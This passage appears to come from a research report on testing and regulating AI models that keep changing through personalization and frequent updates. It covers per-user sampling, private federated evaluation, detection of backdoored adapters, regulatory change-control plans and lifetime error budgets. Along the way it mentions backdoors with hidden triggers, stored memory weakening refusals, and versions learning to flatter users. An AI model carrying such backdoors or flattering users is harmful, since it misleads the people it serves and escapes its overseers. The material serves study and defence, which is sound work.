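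Cursor lists Composer 2.5 at $0.68 per task, so 90,000 runs would cost about $61,000. Each version should also get different prompts where possible, so the test can reveal more kinds of faults.

### Which users to include

A random sample contains few unusual users. If 1% of users have memories more than two years old, a sample of 300 will include about three of them, and has a 5% chance of including none. Stratified sampling divides users into groups and samples each separately. With 300 versions from each group, the developer could set a separate 1% limit for heavy users, for speakers of a less common language and for people with old memories. To estimate the overall rate, the developer weights each group's result by its share of all users.

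Heavy users should be tested as a separate group because their versions have had more data to learn from. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) reports that 100 personal adapters for tagging movies raised accuracy by 12.0 points averaged over all requests, but by only 2.7 points averaged over users, because people with long histories gained more. Harmful changes could be spread just as unevenly across users.

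A few people can also dominate an average over requests. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies how to move personal adapters from one shared model to the next. One user accounted for 56% of the test items in its movie-tagging data, so it excludes that person and averages the results over the other 19 users.

Stratifying can still miss bad versions concentrated in a group that nobody defined, such as people who argue with the model late at night.

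### A check on each device

Each device could also test its own version and send the results to a server that combines them, which is called federated evaluation. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) describes doing this with a small Google model that predicts the next word a person will type. Each phone set aside the most recent 20% of its stored text, trained a personal model on the rest, and compared the personal and shared models on the text it had set aside. It sent Google only the accuracy figures.

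With the best training settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 19%, and 47% of users gained at least 2 points. Another choice of settings lowered the average by 1.9 points. The average could also be misleading. At one batch size, the average gain was 1.5 points with the higher of two learning rates and 1.8 with the lower. But 39% of users gained at least 2 points at the higher rate, compared with 29% at the lower rate. The higher rate also produced more large losses.

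Wang and colleagues proposed using the same comparison as a gate, so that a phone would adopt its personal model only if that model performed better than the shared one. They did not test the gate in live use. Its main advantage is that it would cover every user, including those a sample would miss.

One phone has little data for deciding whether its personal model is better than the shared one. Suppose it has 100 test cases and the two models differ in correctness on 20 of them. If the personal model is really 3 percentage points less accurate, it will still do at least as well as the shared model on this test about a third of the time. In *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, which describes Apple's system, Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021) considered results from individual devices too uncertain and relied only on totals from many devices.

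The phone also needs correct answers to compare with the model's output. For app suggestions, Paulik and colleagues could use the app the person opened. Speech recognition is harder to test because people correct only the mistakes they notice. One remedy is to have a slower, more accurate model supply the answers.

Neither kind of answer would show whether a chatbot has stopped refusing dangerous requests. A gate based on the user's own reactions could even favor flattery. So the device would also have to run a fixed safety suite, perhaps overnight while it charges.

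### Adding up private results

The developer could run the two-level sample on its own servers if it stores users' adapters and memories there. This doesn't require reading anyone's conversations, but a version's answers may still contain private details from its memory. When the versions are on people's phones, the developer has to collect results without collecting those details.

Google's recent systems can do this for some tasks. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes one in which phones encrypt their data so that only approved software inside secure hardware can read it. Google's Recorder app uses the system to sort transcripts by topic with a small language model. Lagzdin and Ramage say a model in the same hardware can also grade summaries generated on phones.

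The system then adds random noise to the totals, a method called differential privacy. With the setting in Google's example, one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7. The standard method would typically change a simple count of failing phones by one or two. That hardly matters if 300 of 30,000 phones fail, but it hides whether any particular phone failed. Testers can therefore use the totals to estimate the average or the share of bad versions, but by design they can't use them to identify the worst one. A phone can still act on its own result without reporting it.

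Researchers regularly find ways to extract data from secure hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a newer design in which encryption prevents the server from reading individual results even if the hardware's protection fails. Each phone sends its result in a single message, whereas older protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds. Google plans to use the design to measure how well Android's safety classifiers work.

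Privacy technology doesn't make the sample representative. Apple's system included only people who had opted in, and only when their devices were idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. Some devices might also send false results. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) describes a protocol in which a device can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its score meets a threshold without revealing the score.

### Simulated users and the worst version

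These methods all test versions that people already have. To find problems earlier, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose sandboxes in which many copies of a system build up long histories with simulated users. At intervals, evaluators pause the learning, run tests and then let the history continue. They can write the inputs themselves, have simulated users react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next.

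Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. The students in Jain and colleagues' study sent queries at a rate of about 2,350 a year. Simulating a year for 300 such users would take about 700,000 exchanges, and testing each user's version monthly on 300 prompts would add about 1.1 million runs. The total is less than a fifth of what a service with 10 million daily requests handles in one day.

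Making simulated users realistic is the harder problem. Jackson and colleagues found a programmer's computer much easier to simulate than the programmer, and say that simulated users inevitably introduce error. If 300 simulated versions pass, the 1% limit applies only to the simulated population. A developer could check how well it applies to real users' versions by comparing the simulated versions with those of volunteers who have used the product for the same length of time.

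A sandbox also lets evaluators search deliberately for bad versions. They could start many histories, keep the ones that weakened refusals most, and extend those in several directions. A single success proves that a bad version is reachable and shows how many exchanges it took. A bad version reached through 20 ordinary requests would be far more worrying than one that required thousands of carefully chosen requests.

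A search that finds no harmful behavior proves much less than one that does. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a learning system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behavior it tends to settle into. Every simulated history could lead to a harmless attractor while some rare sequence of requests leads to a harmful one. They present this as a possibility and report no experiments, so it is unclear how common such harmful attractors are or how well a search would find them.

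### Reading an adapter's weights

Analyzing an adapter's weights can take far less computation than running 300 prompts on every version. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict an adapter's score on a science test from its weights alone. The same adapter can have many different weight files, because doubling one of its two matrices and halving the other leaves their product unchanged, so the method first converts each adapter to a standard form. On new adapters for the same model, the predictions were off by an average of 0.32 points.

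The method was much worse at identifying an adapter's training data. When Han and colleagues used it to predict which emotions appeared in the training text, the AUC was 0.61 (guessing gives 0.5). A developer could perhaps use an adapter's weights to estimate a score it already measures, but not to discover an unexpected change.

Weights can also reveal some deliberate attacks. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) notes that an adapter with a backdoor can still do well on ordinary tests. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) adds that running the model can expose a backdoor only if the prompts come close to the unknown trigger. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by summarizing each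 adapter's weights in 20 numbers. Their classifier correctly classified every test adapter for three small models. Ordinary drift may not leave such a clear pattern, however, and among 10 million users, even a 0.1% false alarm rate would flag 10,000 harmless adapters.

Another approach is to have the changed model describe its own changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of model versions to mention a hidden topic after a trigger. They then trained one adapter that, when added to any of these versions, made it name its topic. On 100 new versions of one model, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. The same adapter scored 1.25 on versions trained on news stories. An adapter trained to report the trigger failed on all 100 versions.

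In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and more varied training. They gave their adapter to an AI investigator, which had ten guesses to identify the hidden fault in each of 56 models. It succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Building such an adapter takes a lot of resources, but applying it to another version takes few, so the method suits testing large numbers of versions. A serious drawback is that the adapter raises many false alarms, often describing faults from its own training that the tested model doesn't have.

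Those faults were deliberate, whereas a user's version would mostly change by accident. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez et al., 2026) tested this harder case with 213 public adapters, many trained for purposes unrelated to safety. It measured how each adapter changed responses to harmful requests, then trained models to report whether they had become safer, riskier or neither. On adapters and kinds of harm not seen in training, the best method was right 56.3% of the time for one model and 51.9% for another, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for always giving the most common answer in the training data.

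Even a weak screen could help the developer choose which versions to test. Suppose 0.1% of versions are bad, and a screen flags 1% of all versions but catches half of the bad ones. Then 5% of the flagged versions are bad, so a test of 300 flagged versions would include about 15 bad ones, compared with an average of 0.3 in a random sample of the same size. The developer would still need a random sample to estimate how many bad versions the screen missed. Screening an adapter doesn't cover stored memory, which needs its own check.

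### Limiting what personalization can change

Restricting how the versions can differ may be easier than testing them all. *UbiHearo* (2026) describes an assistant that explains nearby sounds to deaf and hard-of-hearing people. The assistant keeps the shared model frozen and learns each user's corrections in a small adapter at the output. A setting controls how strongly the adapter acts.

A hard cap on how much each user's adapter can change the shared model's output would limit how far even the worst version could stray. Suppose the shared model chooses from a fixed list of alerts, and the software lets an adapter raise or lower the logarithm of each alert's unnormalized probability by at most 1. No alert can then become more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as in the shared model. An alert with a 0.01% probability could rise only to 0.074% in any user's version, but if two alerts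 had a 50% probability each, an adapter could still raise one to 88%. This doesn't work for chat, because the factor of 7.4 can compound with every token.

For a chatbot, the developer could turn personalization off for some requests. A fixed classifier might send anything about weapons to the shared model, without the user's adapter or memory. Running one suite on the shared model would then cover those answers for every user, except when the classifier missed a request. Withholding the memory is also more reliable than instructing the model how to use it. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, such instructions restored only some of the lost refusals.

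Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate. If a version stopped learning after six months of use, for example, simulated histories would only have to cover six months.

### Versions that change during the test

Because a version may change during its test, the developer should copy the adapter and memory at the same moment and turn off learning in the copy, so that the test questions don't become part of the user's memory. The result describes the population on the day of sampling. If 0.1% of versions turned bad each day, a 1% upper limit on the share of bad versions would grow to about 2% in ten days. A new random sample each week would show the current share, and retesting some of the same users would show how quickly individual versions change.

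Replacing the shared model changes every version at once. Chen and colleagues kept users' adapters and switched the shared model to a newer release with the same structure. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and dropped for 18 of the 19 users. The switch made 23% of previously correct answers wrong. The developer therefore has to test the new model with a sample of existing adapters, even if the model passes its own suite.

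Chen and colleagues instead trained a new adapter on the phone to imitate the user's old version. In three larger upgrades, this kept average accuracy within 2 points of its earlier level, but 13–15% of previously correct answers became wrong. The new adapter also tended to copy the old version's mistakes, so an upgrade done this way could carry a fault from one shared model to the next.

### Resetting to the shared model

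A reset removes the user's adapter and memory and returns them to a version the developer has tested thoroughly. It works even when nobody knows what went wrong, and a phone can do it without revealing anything about its owner. But if the old conversations remain available for training, the model may learn the same fault again.

Users also lose what the model had learned about them. When Chen and colleagues replaced personal adapters with a general one during the three upgrades, movie-tagging accuracy fell by 12 to 15 points, from 54–59%. A less drastic option is to restore the last personal adapter that passed its checks. One adapter in their study takes up 35 megabytes, so a phone could easily keep several, along with a copy of the memory from the same date.

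A reset button helps only users who notice a problem. Someone whose version has learned to flatter them may never press it, so the device also needs to automatically reset a version that fails a safety check.

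## How do regulators approve products that will keep changing?

Cursor decides for itself which tests a new version of Composer must pass, but makers of medical devices and aircraft usually need a regulator's approval. That approval normally applies to one version, and the maker has to apply again if it later changes the product in a way that could affect safety. It is hard to decide which changes are substantial enough to require a new application. If nearly every change requires one, a model that changes every few hours can't stay on the market. If small changes are exempt, they could add up to a very different product that nobody has reviewed.

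According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, doesn't allow devices to learn while in use and requires that the same input always give the same result. A maker can retrain the model and release an update, but a new algorithm normally requires a new submission. If only the training data changed, the maker has to submit again when performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version.

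Whether an update meets that trigger depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. If an update lowered accuracy from 90% to 87%, a comparison with 200 separate cases per version would usually miss the drop, while one with 10,000 would almost certainly detect it.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a maker seek approval for future changes to a device together with the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, and if the FDA authorizes it, changes made according to the plan need no further submission. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends the same three parts for a plan as the December 2024 edition.

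The first part describes each planned change. In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends that the maker include only a limited number of specific changes that it can test. The maker also states whether the changes will be automatic, how often they will happen, and whether they will be the same on every device. The FDA allows for updates that differ between hospitals or even patients, but the maker has to explain what local conditions justify the differences.

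The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker sets the pass marks beforehand and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so that a series of small drops in performance is easier to notice. If an update fails because of the planned change itself, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the update.

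The third part is an impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the changes could affect one another, and describes their cumulative effect.

Plans are optional. If a maker has one, a significant change outside the plan, or one made by a method other than the one in the plan, will probably need a new submission. The FDA can seize a device or seek a court order if the maker breaks these rules.

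### What the evidence looks like

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of a hospital monitor that warns staff when a patient becomes unstable plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. To release the update, the maker must show that false alarms fall significantly and that sensitivity, the share of unstable patients the monitor detects, is no more than a set margin below the original device's.

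Showing that an update is not worse than the original by more than a set margin takes a lot of data. Suppose the original monitor detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is 2 percentage points. Treating the 90% as exact, the maker would need to test about 2,000 unstable patients to give an equally good update an 80% chance of passing and an update exactly 2 points worse a 2.5% chance. On Composer's five-hour cycle, fresh test data for every update would require about 9,500 unstable patients a day. The maker could reuse the same patients' data, but the FDA asks makers who do this how they would prevent developers from learning too much about the test set.

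In a second version of the example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Similarly, a plan for software that examines skin lesions could cover new smartphones with good enough cameras, but not a switch to thermal images.

Makers have already used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated model had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the maker checked that the update performed no worse than the previous version for particular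 groups of patients.

Such a plan works best for updates with a narrow purpose, as do the change envelopes that Usama and Qadir tested, so it would be hard to write a plan for Composer.

### Has the FDA authorized a device that learns continuously?

There is no good evidence that the FDA has authorized a device that keeps learning after deployment, although by June 2026 it had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt over time. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) still described marketed devices as generally locked. The FDA's guidance does cover devices that keep learning, as agency staff confirmed in a webinar on the *Final Guidance* (2025). They advised makers to set clear limits on automatic updates and to discuss them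 with the agency before applying.

Afdideh and colleagues note that US and European regulators tell makers what to control without specifying the metrics or thresholds that should trigger an update or rollback. They built software, also called AEGIS, that applies such rules automatically, and tested it on models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They designed some of the later rounds of data to trigger each possible decision.

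The first model detected 72.3% of sepsis cases in a fixed test set. AEGIS could send a new version to doctors for review if its sensitivity fell more than 1.5 points below that. This happened in the seventh round of retraining, when sensitivity fell to 70.2%. Comparing that version only with the original would have shown a loss of about 2 points, but it was nearly 11 points worse than the previous version, which had reached 80.9%. AEGIS approved the next version even though its sensitivity was slightly lower, at 69.7%.

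In the last round, Afdideh and colleagues corrupted the data. AEGIS rejected the retrained model, whose sensitivity fell to 42.8%, but the released model also failed on the corrupted data, so the team had no version it could safely use. A plan that relies on keeping the released model whenever a retrained one fails doesn't cover this situation.

AEGIS monitors the released model separately because ordinary safety reporting can miss a slow decline in accuracy. The FDA's database collects reports of adverse events, and no one has to report a gradual decline as one. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, which judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness.

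Agency staff said in the webinar that the guidance on change plans covers generative AI models but has no specific recommendations for them. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked how it should evaluate such devices before release and monitor them afterward.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk AI system, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include applicant-screening software and many medical devices. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment.

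Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) adds that a change is not substantial if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

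The exemption covers predetermined changes to the system "and its performance", so a provider must say in advance both that its model will keep learning and how its performance may change. The technical documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply. An unplanned change that leaves the system compliant isn't a substantial modification either, but the provider needs a way to test that the system still complies.

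The Act also has a rule about feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a skin cancer model underestimates the risk for people with dark skin. Doctors who rely on it order fewer biopsies for them and confirm fewer cancers, so the new training data seem to support the model's mistake. Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. Running a regression suite on each version is not enough, because the provider has to examine how the model's answers affect the labels in its next batch of data.

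Article 72 requires the provider to systematically collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life and use them to check that the system still complies. Evidence from the first assessment is therefore not enough, even if every later change was planned.

None of this has been tested much in practice. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that in July 2026 the EU adopted amendments postponing the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices to August 2028. The European Commission may also relax some of the Act's requirements where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, and has until August 2, 2027 to set out the details.

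Until then, medical device law matters more. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* notes that this law has no explicit provision for approving algorithms that teach themselves after release. A significant change requires a new assessment, and Freyer and colleagues say the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell a device with a static model. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that would add change control plans to the law, but it was still under negotiation in August 2026.

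Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but think they won't solve the problem, because a maker can include only changes it can foresee, which excludes open-ended learning. They suggest that regulators define what evidence and monitoring a change outside the plan would need, and what should trigger a reassessment.

### Aircraft

Aviation authorities have so far concentrated on models that stay fixed in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models frozen at approval and excludes those that learn in operation. The applicant has to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that its data represent those conditions, and then verify both the trained model and the version installed on the aircraft's hardware.

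In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A maker can still collect data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the result as a new version.

Aviation's strict safety targets help explain this caution. For large aircraft, a failure that could cause a catastrophe generally has to be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Approval therefore also depends on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the system. If the model kept learning in flight, much of that evidence would describe an earlier version.

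### When does a general-purpose model need a new assessment?

Neither the EU nor California requires a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before release. Developers of the most capable models assess the risks themselves and report on them. The closest equivalent to a substantial modification is therefore a change that requires a new assessment or report.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that signs this chapter must reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, for example by further training that materially changes the model's capabilities. If the company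 made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

A stream of small updates could trigger this rule, but only if the developer compares each new version with the last one it fully assessed. The developer has a strong incentive not to look for a material change, since a full assessment can't be completed within a five-hour cycle.

The code partly deals with this by requiring a company to update its report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. A model updated every five hours could go through about 880 versions between reports.

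California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer must publish a report that includes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Each large developer explains in its own published safety framework how it decides what counts as "substantially modified", which the law does not define. A stream of small updates would therefore count only if the developer had chosen a rule that adds them up, such as a limit on total drift since the last report.

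A company that adapts somebody else's model may escape the EU rules for longer. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it generally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to modify the model. Suppose the original model has 100 billion weights and took 10²⁵ operations to train, and each update trains it on a billion tokens. At a standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, each update takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Even if the compute for all the updates were added together, the company would need about 5,600 updates to reach a third. At one every five hours, that would take more than three years, and the model's behavior could change substantially long before then.

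### Wilf-Townsend's argument

Wilf-Townsend (2025), a Georgetown University law professor, criticizes thresholds like these in his essay *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*. He argues that training compute will be a weaker indicator of what a model can do once users can add to its abilities. If each person's use changes their own version, there will be at least as many models as users, and regulators will struggle to tell which ones need attention.

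Pre-release audits would lose value for the same reason. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a model that passes a safety test on biological weapons and then slowly gains dangerous abilities through work at a drug company or university laboratory. Users could also wear down the developer's safeguards, perhaps without meaning to.

He then asks who should be liable for the harm. In his example, a developer releases a model that doesn't discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but is much less able to detect or prevent it than the developer. Rules that focus on how AI companies behave rather than on individual models could also miss this, because the change happens after those companies have finished their work.

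Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might monitor models continuously, examine individual users' versions, or control how developers allow models to change. He acknowledges that examining individual versions would raise privacy concerns, and that the discussion is speculative because general-purpose models don't yet learn this way.

His argument about liability is much stronger for user-specific versions of a model than for a shared one. Cursor trains, tests and releases every Composer update, so it keeps the expertise and the control, and a regulator would know whom to hold responsible. The FDA's plans show that regulators can control how a model changes, at least when its purpose is narrow enough for the maker to describe the changes in advance.

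The problem with compute thresholds seems harder to fix. SB 53 counts a developer's later training toward its threshold, but stored memory adds no training compute and can still weaken a model's refusals, as it did for Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

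## Do many passed tests add up to a lifetime guarantee?

Under a change control plan, a maker can keep releasing updates as long as each passes a test agreed in advance. A test that wrongly passes 5% of bad updates may be good enough for a single release, but a model updated every five hours has 1,752 updates a year. With that many, some bad updates will probably pass by luck. Small losses that the test allows can also add up to a large one, even if the test has no errors.

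### False passes accumulate

Suppose an update is bad if its failure rate is above some limit, and each bad update has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tests every update on new cases, the chance that at least one of *G* bad updates gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᴳ.

If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad updates, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 100 bad updates is 99.4%. The chance exceeds one half after 14 bad updates. With a stricter test that wrongly passes 0.5%, it exceeds one half after 139.

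Most updates to a real product are presumably not bad. But if 1 in 20 were, a model updated every five hours would have about 88 bad updates a year, and on average more than four of them would pass the tests. The chance that no bad update would pass all year would be about 1%.

A fault in one version may well persist after the next update, even if that update comes only five hours later. The update usually starts from the same weights and learns from users' reactions to the faulty version.

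### Bio-creep

In drug development, a noninferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If trials compare each new drug only with the one approved just before it, quality can decline a little with every approval, which statisticians call bio-creep.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied the same problem in diagnostic software. The work was prompted by an early FDA proposal to let makers change devices without a new review each time. The researchers simulated a maker that keeps proposing new versions. A version was acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity was more than 5 percentage points below that of the version it was compared with, and at least one of them was higher.

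The paper tests several policies. "Reset" compares each proposal with the latest approved version, and "Baseline" compares it with the first one. Two stricter policies, BAC and BABR, require a proposal to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. BABR limits them relative to the number of proven improvements, so a maker whose versions keep getting better can run more tests.

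In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from one proposal to the next. Every step was within the margin, but each pair of steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while, then alternately worsened and improved. The table shows the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end of 50 runs. Specificity was similar.

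| Policy | Compared with | Declining proposals | Alternating proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, since the first version stays | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | Every approved version | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset lost about 7 points when the proposals kept getting worse. Baseline prevented that, but when the proposals alternated, it allowed later versions to lose much of what earlier ones had gained, because each version only had to be acceptable compared with a weak original. Only the policies that compared each proposal with every approved version did well in both simulations.

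The extra caution delays good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated a maker that retrained its model on a growing dataset, specificity under BAC ended less than a point below that of a policy of approving everything. But averaged over the 40 time steps, it was 85.8% under BAC and 92.8% when every version was approved, because patients waited longer for the better versions under BAC.

BAC also performed poorly when the patient population kept changing. In that simulation, some bad proposals looked better than the current version for a while. Sensitivity under BAC ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a maker that never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for controlling errors over a series of tests require the data to come from the same distribution throughout.

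None of this amounts to a lifetime guarantee. In the simulations, BAC allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in a window of about 15 time steps. If each step were one update and updates came every five hours, that would permit more than 20 bad approvals a year. An infinitely long window would limit bad approvals over the model's lifetime, but the policy would gradually use up its allowance for errors and approve very little. Feng and colleagues concluded that their policies couldn't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

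### One error budget for every update

False passes can be limited for an unlimited number of updates if the test gets stricter each time. The developer chooses a total error budget δ, the largest acceptable chance of ever passing a bad update. Update *r* then gets the share

δᵣ = 6δ/(π²*r*²).

The test for update *r* must have at most a δᵣ = 6δ/(π²*r*²) chance of passing the update if it is bad. The chance that any bad update ever passes is then at most the sum of these limits. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, that sum is δ, even if the updates never end.

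Suppose the total budget is 5%, a bad update is one that fails on more than 1% of requests, and an update passes its test only if it has no failures. A model with a 1% failure rate has about an e^(−0.01*n*) chance of having no failures in *n* independent cases, so keeping that chance to δᵣ takes about 100 × ln(1/δᵣ) cases.

| Update | Chance of passing if bad, at most | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
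| 1st | 3.0% | 350 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 810 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 1,270 |
| 1,752nd, after a year | 0.000001% | 1,840 |

A single test with a 5% error rate would take about 300 cases. The last update of the year needs only about six times as many, although its allowed error rate is millions of times smaller. The number of cases grows slowly because each additional clean case makes a lucky pass about 1% less likely, and these reductions compound.

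The whole year would take about 2.9 million fresh cases, which would cost about $2 million to run at Composer 2.5's public price of $0.68 per task. A failure limit of 0.01% would require 100 times as many cases and cost about $200 million. The size of each test therefore depends far more on the failure limit than on how many updates came before it.

Requiring a perfect score can block a good update. A version that fails on 0.1% of requests, a tenth of the limit, has only a 16% chance of passing all 1,840 cases. If the developer instead ran about 3,100 cases and allowed up to five failures, this version would pass about 91% of the time, and the guarantee would still hold.

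Every attempted update, including those that fail, has to use up a share of the error budget. Otherwise a developer could keep resubmitting bad updates at the same error level until one passed. *SGM* (2025), a study of systems that modify themselves, warns that restarting the budget also breaks the guarantee. If a developer started a new 5% budget every January, the limit on the chance of a false pass over ten years would be 50%.

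The amount of evidence also has to keep growing. If the developer never ran more than 1,000 cases per update, even a perfect score would stop being enough after about 26 updates, or less than six days on a five-hour cycle. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies the general conflict between limiting lifetime risk and continuing to improve. Lifetime risk is bounded only if the chances of accepting bad updates add up to a finite total, but endless improvement requires the chances of accepting good updates to add up to an infinite one. The paper proves that in some settings no check can achieve both when the allowed risk shrinks as quickly as 1/*r*². *SGM* reaches a similar limit for tests whose evidence stays bounded, and notes that collecting more evidence for later updates can avoid it.

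### Continual validation

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies an error budget of this kind to AI agents that analyze data. Such an agent might decide whether a new product feature increases sales. A false positive occurs when it decides that the feature does, but the feature has no effect. The agent's instructions, tools and decision rules keep changing, and any change could make false positives more common.

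Their method, continual validation, aims to keep the chance of a false positive at or below 5% in every study. For each proposed update, a separate program called the validator takes these steps:

1. Freeze the new version, including its language model, instructions, tools and thresholds.
2. Give the update its share of the error budget, counting every earlier attempt.
3. Simulate a fixed number of new datasets for each of several scenarios in which a positive finding would be wrong.
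4. Run the new version and a fixed reference analysis on these datasets, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the new version's false positive rate in each scenario.
5. Deploy the new version if the limit is at most 4.52% in every scenario. Otherwise keep the current one.

The threshold is slightly below 5% to leave room for the validator's own mistakes. In their experiments, the lifetime budget δ was 0.5%, with a fifth of it reserved for checking the reference analysis. If *e*(*v*ᵣ, θ) is the false positive rate of update *r* in scenario θ, the theorem says that

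P(some update *r* passes although *e*(*v*ᵣ, θ) > 4.52% in a tested scenario θ) ≤ δ.

This holds for any number of updates and any way of choosing them, even if someone searches for a bad version that will pass.

The developer doesn't have to divide the budget among the scenarios. A bad version exceeds the limit in at least one scenario, and it can pass the whole check only if it passes that scenario by chance. Adding scenarios therefore broadens the check without making a false pass more likely, although it gives a good version more chances to fail.

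Continual validation also prevents bio-creep in the false positive rate, because every version must meet the same absolute limit. Using the same reference analysis each time reduces the number of simulated datasets the tests need. If a version makes a positive finding only when the reference does, testing it with the settings from one of the experiments takes 1,414 simulated datasets per scenario at the first update and 4,050 at the thousandth. Without the reference, testing a version with the same false positive rate would take about 28,000 at the first update.

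Sun and colleagues tested the method on two agents. One decided whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. The other decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app. In each of ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed an update meant to make the agent more useful. The researchers repeated the process 20 times.

Without validation, the false positive rate reached 0.098 for the drug agent and 0.183 for the shopping agent. With continual validation, it was at most 0.045 and 0.044. The validated agents' power, or chance of detecting a real effect, was 82% and 96% of that achieved by an ideal selector that knew how each version would perform.

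Testing only for improvement did not reliably limit false positives. Under a rule that deployed any update shown to increase power, the shopping agent's false positive rate reached 0.817 in its worst run. An agent that reports effects more often will detect more real ones but also make more false claims.

In one run, Claude proposed that the shopping agent check its data every day, which raised the false positive rate to 0.17. The validator rejected the update. Claude then wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only when the evidence was very strong, and the final version had a false positive rate of 0.043.

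Ten updates would take about two days on a five-hour cycle, so these experiments can't show what happens over a lifetime. With a false-pass budget of 0.5%, 20 runs would also usually produce no false passes. The case for the lifetime guarantee therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions.

### Why it works for data analysis

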